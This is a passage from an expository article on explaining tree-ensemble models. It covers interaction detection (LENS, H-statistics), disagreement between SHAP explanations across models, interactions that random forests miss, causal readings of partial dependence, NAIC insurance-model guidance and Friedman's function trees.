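| Pair | Average rank by energy | Share of the pattern reproduced | Splits in which LENS kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | 1.0 | 90% | 5 of 5 |
| Driver's age and bonus-malus level | 2.2 | 62% | 5 of 5 |
| Driver's age and region | 4.4 | 50% | 5 of 5 |
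| Vehicle age and region | 4.6 | 10% | 0 of 5 |
| Bonus-malus level and region | 5.4 | 20% | 1 of 5 |
| Vehicle power and driver's age | 19.6 | 80% | 5 of 5 |
| Vehicle brand and fuel type | 20.0 | 99% | 5 of 5 |

Most of the interaction between vehicle age and brand comes from new cars of one brand, coded B12. They had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands. Both models learned this pattern. The pair of vehicle age and region was among the five strongest in four of the five splits, but the two models learned different corrections for new cars in each region. Each correction was based on between a few hundred and a few thousand cars.

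Eleven pairs appeared in at least four of the five splits. They include all five interactions that one earlier actuarial study identified and all five that had a nonzero H-statistic in another study's boosted model, which gives the list some outside support. However, the latter study's selection procedure also recommended the interaction between bonus-malus level and region, which LENS kept in only one split. The insurance result hardly depends on the scale floor, since removing it adds only one pair on average. It depends more on the rule that the second model must reproduce a quarter of a pair's strength. Raising that to half cuts the list from 12 pairs to 6.4.

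The floor mattered much more on two credit datasets, where XGBoost predicted no better than an additive model. With the floor, LENS kept about two pairs in one dataset and five in the other, and the additive model's error stayed the same or fell slightly. Without it, LENS kept 23 and 35 pairs, and the error rose. Even the short lists changed a lot from split to split, which means few of those pairs are reliable.

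Splitting the data reduces power somewhat, because each model trains on only a third of the rows that are not held out for testing. When Gao and Sun gave each model 20,000 insurance policies instead of about 184,000, LENS kept 6.6 pairs on average. With so little data, XGBoost predicted worse than the additive model. Adding the pairs LENS kept to the additive model gave better predictions than either, and better predictions than adding all 36 pairs.

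## What do these measures leave unknown about an opaque model?

How much you can learn about a tree ensemble depends on what you have access to. A loan applicant or an outside auditor may only be able to submit inputs and read predictions, while the lender also has the trees, the training data and the training code.

### What each kind of access allows

| What you have | Measures you can calculate |
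|---|---|
| Predictions for inputs you choose, and a sample of realistic rows | Partial dependence, individual curves, accumulated local effects, H-statistics, interaction energy, SHAP values with marginal averaging |
| The same, plus the rows' outcomes | Permutation importance, ordinary or conditional |
| The stored trees | Split gain, split count, path-dependent TreeSHAP |
| The trees, the training data and a record of which rows each tree used | Breiman's permutation importance, corrected gain, Sobol-MDA |
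| The training data and the learning algorithm | Refitting importance, iLOCO, PINT, DIAMOND, LENS, null distributions for H |

FAST is not in the table because it scores pairs directly from the outcomes and needs no fitted ensemble.

You can answer some questions about the model from its predictions alone. If changing one variable in one row changes the prediction, the model uses that variable. If the size of that change depends on the value of a second variable, with the rest of the row held fixed, the two variables interact. Finding no such effect proves less, because it may appear only at combinations of values you haven't tried.

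An outsider may be unable to get the hundreds of thousands of predictions that H² can take for one pair of variables if the service charges for queries or limits them. The result also depends on which rows the outsider has. Many services return only a decision, which can show an interaction that the underlying score doesn't have. Suppose a lender gives one point for a high income and one for a long credit history, and approves only applicants with two points. The score is additive, but a high income changes the decision only for applicants with a long credit history, so someone who sees only the decisions will find an interaction.

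Queries alone cannot show whether a model's predictions are right, whether an interaction it has learned also exists in the real world, or whether the same algorithm would learn that interaction again from new data. Answering these questions requires outcome data or retraining. A model's owner can also falsify the explanations they supply.

### Accurate models that disagree

Full access to one model does not settle what the data support, because another model may predict about as well while relying on other variables. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens on 24 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. He or she trained four tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression on each dataset, with default settings and three random seeds. For each test row where all five models predicted the same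 class (about 68% of test rows), the analysis ranked the variables by SHAP value in each model and calculated the rank correlation between every two models, where 1 means the same order.

Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosted ensembles | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| A boosted ensemble and the random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
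| A tree ensemble and the logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

The two models' top three variables differed in 76.8% of comparisons. The figure was 87.6% for comparisons between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression, which implies about 70% for two tree ensembles. On census data about income, XGBoost's main variables were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore draw different conclusions about two models that put the same people in the same class.

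Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model. A linear model's SHAP value for a variable cannot depend on the other variables, whereas a tree's can, so the two must differ when the data contain interactions. This is a plausible cause, but the models were less comparable than they appear from the reported figures. Two models can predict the same class even if one gives it a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. The logistic regression was also about three percentage points less accurate than the trees, and its SHAP values came from a sampling method instead of TreeSHAP. The gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 when LIME replaced SHAP on five datasets.

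Thackshanaramana emphasises a smaller experiment in which two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. The correlation of 1 is very weak evidence because XGBoost does no random sampling by default, so the two models were probably identical.

The disagreement among the tree ensembles is more worrying for people who use them, because those models had nearly the same accuracy, between 81.8% and 82.7%. Some of the disagreement may come from path-dependent TreeSHAP, which can give different attributions for the same function when the trees are built differently. The rest reflects real differences between the fitted functions.

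If you can train several models, you can check for this problem one row at a time. Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlations over all pairs of models that agree on the row's class. When four models had an average above 0.7, their explanation agreed with that of a fifth model 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as these agreement rates, so the thresholds may work less well elsewhere.

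### Interactions that a forest never learns

A measure can also miss something important because the model missed it. Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, studied pure interactions, in which neither variable has an effect without the other, as with the two coins. Their main example has six independent variables, each uniform between 0 and 1:

$$Y = \sum_{j=3}^{6} x_j + 10\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) + \text{noise}$$

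The interaction accounts for about two-thirds of the variance of the true function. But if a tree splits on $x_1$ first, the average outcome is the same on both sides, because $x_2$ is as often above 0.5 as below it, so the split does not lower the variance. The greedy search splits on $x_3$ instead, because a split in the middle of $x_3$ lowers the variance by 0.0625.

Splitting on $x_1$ anyway would have been better. Among rows with $x_1$ above 0.5, the interaction averages $2.5(x_2 - 0.5)$, so a split on $x_2$ would lower the variance there by 0.39, six times as much as a split on $x_3$. The algorithm misses this because it scores each split only by the immediate drop in variance.

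Blum and colleagues compared ordinary random forests with three alternatives. Extremely randomized trees choose cut points at random. Random Split Random Forests try several double splits, each a random split followed by the best split on each side, and keep the best one. Interaction Forests can divide the rows by two variables at once, for example by separating rows where both are high or both are low from all the others. The researchers trained each method on 500 rows and chose its settings by cross-validation.

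| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the mean | 1.03 |
| Random forest | 0.51 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.42 |
| Random Split Random Forests | 0.19 |
| Interaction Forests | 0.15 |

A model with perfect main effects and no interaction would have an error of 0.69, so the random forest had learned part of the interaction. Its error fell slowly with more data, and with a million rows it was still higher than that of Interaction Forests or Random Split Random Forests with 5,000 rows. Letting each split choose from fewer variables, which forces some splits onto $x_1$ and $x_2$, did not fix the problem either. Random forests did about as well as Random Split Random Forests when the true function was additive or when the interacting variables also had main effects.

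Blum and colleagues did not test boosted trees. Boosting uses the same greedy search, but its early trees remove most of the main effects, so splitting on $x_3$ has less of an advantage in later trees. Boosted trees may therefore do better on this example.

Permutation importance, SHAP values and interaction energy would all understate the roles of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in such a forest, because they describe only what the forest learned. Refitting without $x_1$ wouldn't help much, since the new forest would have the same weakness. H² would be near 1 even if the forest had learned only a faint trace of the interaction, but it would also be near 1 if the forest had fit a little noise as an interaction between two irrelevant variables.

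You need the outcomes to find the missing interaction, because querying the forest alone can't reveal it. With them, you can fit a different kind of model and see whether the error drops, or use FAST.

### When partial dependence is causal

Even a model that has learned the data perfectly describes how outcomes differ between cases, which may not be how they would change if someone intervened. Zhao and Hastie, who separated causal importance from the other two kinds, also identified when a partial dependence curve does show the effect of an intervention. Its formula is the same as one that Judea Pearl uses in causal inference, the back-door adjustment:

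$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(x_j)] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\setminus j}}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid x_j, X_{\setminus j}\big]\Big]$$

The left side is the average outcome if you set $x_j$ for everyone. The right side is the partial dependence of a model that predicts the true average outcome for every combination of variables. The two sides are equal if the other variables in the model meet two conditions, which together make up Pearl's back-door criterion:

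- None of them is a consequence of $x_j$.
- Together they account for every common cause of $x_j$ and the outcome.

The model must also be accurate at the combinations of feature values that the averaging creates, so extrapolation can make the causal interpretation wrong even when both conditions hold.

For example, suppose half the patients with a disease are severe cases. Doctors give a drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The drug lowers a severe patient's risk from 60 to 40 and a mild patient's from 20 to 0. The three models below all predict accurately from the variables they have.

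| Variables in the model | Partial dependence: change in risk with the drug |
|---|---|
| Drug and severity | −20 |
| Drug only | +4 |
| Drug, severity and a later blood-pressure reading | 0 |

The model with drug and severity gives the drug's true effect. Sicker patients receive the drug, so it looks harmful when severity is left out, with an average risk of 32 for treated patients and 28 for untreated ones. In the last row, the whole benefit is attributed to the blood pressure reading, because the drug works only by lowering blood pressure. That model may well predict best of the three.

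The model and its test error can't show whether the conditions for a causal reading hold, because that depends on how the data were generated. Judging this takes outside knowledge, such as how doctors decide whom to treat. Gain, permutation importance and SHAP values measure a variable's role in the model or in its accuracy, and they need similar assumptions to be read causally. Reading an H-statistic as an interaction between two interventions requires the conditions to hold for both one-variable curves and for the joint function.

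A correct causal estimate can still be the wrong one for a decision. In the pneumonia case, asthma lowered the risk of death under the hospital's policy of giving asthmatic patients extra care, but the hospital needed to know their risk without that care.

### What US insurance regulators ask for

Insurance regulators face these problems because insurers use tree ensembles to set prices. In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and their regulators write common guidance through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), which covers random forests and boosted trees in car and home insurance, lists the information a regulator may want and ranks each item from 1 (needed to begin a review) to 4 (needed only for serious concerns). These are some of the items.

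| Information | Level |
|---|---|
| Number and depth of the trees, and how the insurer chose them | 1 |
| The reason for any use of interactions, and their impact | 1 |
| A plot for each variable, with a rational explanation of the relationship | 1 |
| Variable importance plots, and how the insurer calculated importance | 1 |
| Documentation from which someone could reproduce any rate | 1 |
| An account of how the insurer dealt with overfitting | 2 |
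| A correlation matrix of the variables | 3 |

The plots can show partial dependence, accumulated local effects or Shapley values. Insurers should consider possible causes, but the guidance calls proof of causation "neither practical nor expected". It warns that partial dependence assumes the variables are independent, and that a variable with low importance may still be useful through its interactions.

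The guidance does not name the H-statistic or any other measure of interaction, and it does not explain how to identify interactions in an ensemble where nearly every pair of variables interacts at least slightly. An insurer could supply a plot for every variable and still fail to reveal an important interaction, because effects that cancel out when averaged produce a flat curve.

The NAIC task force adopted a Model Review Manual on 4 November 2025, according to its minutes (*Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting*, 2025). The manual covers technical reviews that NAIC staff carry out at a state's request. Under the August draft (NAIC, 2025), the staff have no regulatory authority and do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model. Each state decides whether the model complies with its laws.

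The manual's checklists separate information that staff need for a full review from information they only sometimes need. NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), a set of meeting papers, includes an October draft with a separate checklist for tree ensembles. Insurers objected to parts of the earlier version. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wanted to drop the rational explanation for each variable from the checklist for generalized linear models. It argued that insurers select variables by their correlation with losses, and that asking for explanations adds subjective judgement. In comments on the draft, staff rejected the request.

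The American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected to documenting tree ensembles in full. It said that insurers could print every tree, but that the printout might add no insight, and that a table of every possible combination was not feasible. The trade group has an interest in lighter requirements, but it is right about the printout, which would let a regulator check that the insurer charged the rate it filed but give little help in judging whether the rate makes sense.

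### Models that people can read

One alternative is to use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones, as Cynthia Rudin urged for high-stakes decisions in a 2019 article that Thackshanaramana cites. If people can read the model's terms, they don't need to choose between SHAP values averaged in different ways, and the explanation can't differ from the model.

Friedman's own example is the function tree, from *Function Trees*. Each node holds a function of one variable, which can be any curve. Multiplying a node's function by those of all the nodes above it gives one term of the model, and the prediction is a constant plus the sum of the terms:

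$$\hat F(x) = B_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} B_k(x), \qquad B_k(x) = \prod_{l \in \text{path}(k)} f_l(x_{j(l)})$$

Here $\text{path}(k)$ is the set of nodes from node $k$ up to the root, and $j(l)$ is the variable used at node $l$.

Three nodes reproduce Model A. The prediction starts at the average of 20, and a fever node and a cough node each add or subtract 20. A second cough node, placed below the fever node, adds the interaction by multiplying fever's ±20 by 1 with a cough and by −1 without one.

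The algorithm adds one node at a time, choosing the variable, position and curve that most reduce the error. After each addition it re-estimates the existing curves, and it stops when the error on separate data no longer improves. Friedman compared the results with those of an untuned random forest and of XGBoost, for which he tuned only the model size. An error of 1 in the table means the model did no better than predicting the mean.

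| Data | Function tree | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Simulated, 30 variables | 0.062 | 0.147 | 0.174 |
| Simulated robot arm | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Running time of a graphics-processor program | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The function tree for the robot arm explained 97% of the variance using only two of 32 variables. Friedman's four examples show that accuracy doesn't always require an opaque model. But he selected the examples himself and compared function trees with lightly tuned competitors, so the results don't establish that function trees usually match ensembles.

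Function trees also make partial dependence quick to calculate, because each term separates into a part with the chosen variables and a part without them. Friedman estimated that an exhaustive search for interactions among up to four of the 30 simulated variables would take 36 days on a laptop by direct averaging. Building the function tree took 14.5 seconds, and once the tree had screened out unpromising variables, the search took half a second. He ranks interactions by dividing each one's standard deviation by that of the whole function. This puts every pair on the same scale, unlike the H-statistic he introduced in 2008.

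Readable models keep some of the problems of ensembles. Friedman acknowledges that very strong correlations can produce substantial false interactions in a function tree. The algorithm adds one variable at a time, so, like a random forest, it has no good first step toward finding a pure interaction. Causal conclusions need the same assumptions as they do with ensembles. The model may also be readable only in principle. The graphics-processor data contained a strong interaction among four variables, and Friedman needed a grid of nine heat maps to illustrate it.

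Defenders of ensembles can reply that the two approaches work well together, since an ensemble can find the terms that a readable model needs, as XGBoost and LENS did for the French insurance data. Friedman also fitted function trees to the predictions of ensembles instead of to the outcomes. An outsider with enough queries could do the same. On the simulated data, the tree fitted to XGBoost's predictions closely recovered the true structure. The tree fitted to the random forest's predictions showed that the forest had underestimated a real three-way interaction and contained several false ones.

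But the function tree fitted directly to the outcomes was more accurate than either ensemble on those data, so going through an ensemble was unnecessary there. The ensembles were still useful for comparison. Friedman cautions that a function tree that predicts much worse than XGBoost or a random forest may not describe the data reliably.
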